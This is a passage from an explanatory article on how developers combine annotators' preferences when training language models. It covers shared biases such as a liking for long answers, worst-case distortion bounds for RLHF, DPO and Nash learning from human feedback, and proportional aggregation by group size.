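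A representative pool also doesn't correct biases that everyone shares, because a random sample of the public will have them too. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that direct preference optimization picked up annotators' common liking for long or heavily formatted answers in every setting tested, including a dataset with 227 real annotators. Its adjusted training method removed most of the effect. The developer still has to decide whether to respect a shared bias as a preference or correct it.

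### How to combine the preferences

Once the pool and the answers are satisfactory, the developer still has to choose a rule for combining conflicting preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare rules by the worst-case ratio between the best average satisfaction any model could provide and the average the trained model provides. For Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a model whose answers win at least half of comparisons against any rival's, this ratio is about β/2, where β measures how closely people's choices follow their satisfaction. For RLHF and direct preference optimization, it is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially or without limit when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. These are worst cases, so ordinary results may be much better. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead tries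 to give each group influence in proportion to its size. In the coffee and tea example, if 55% of people always wanted coffee and 45% always wanted tea, a proportional model would suggest coffee about 55% of the time instead of nearly always. The method infers the possible group sizes from the comparisons, so it estimates the make-up of the annotator pool. If older people supply 3% of the labels, a proportional rule will give them about 3% of the influence unless the developer has already corrected the shortage.
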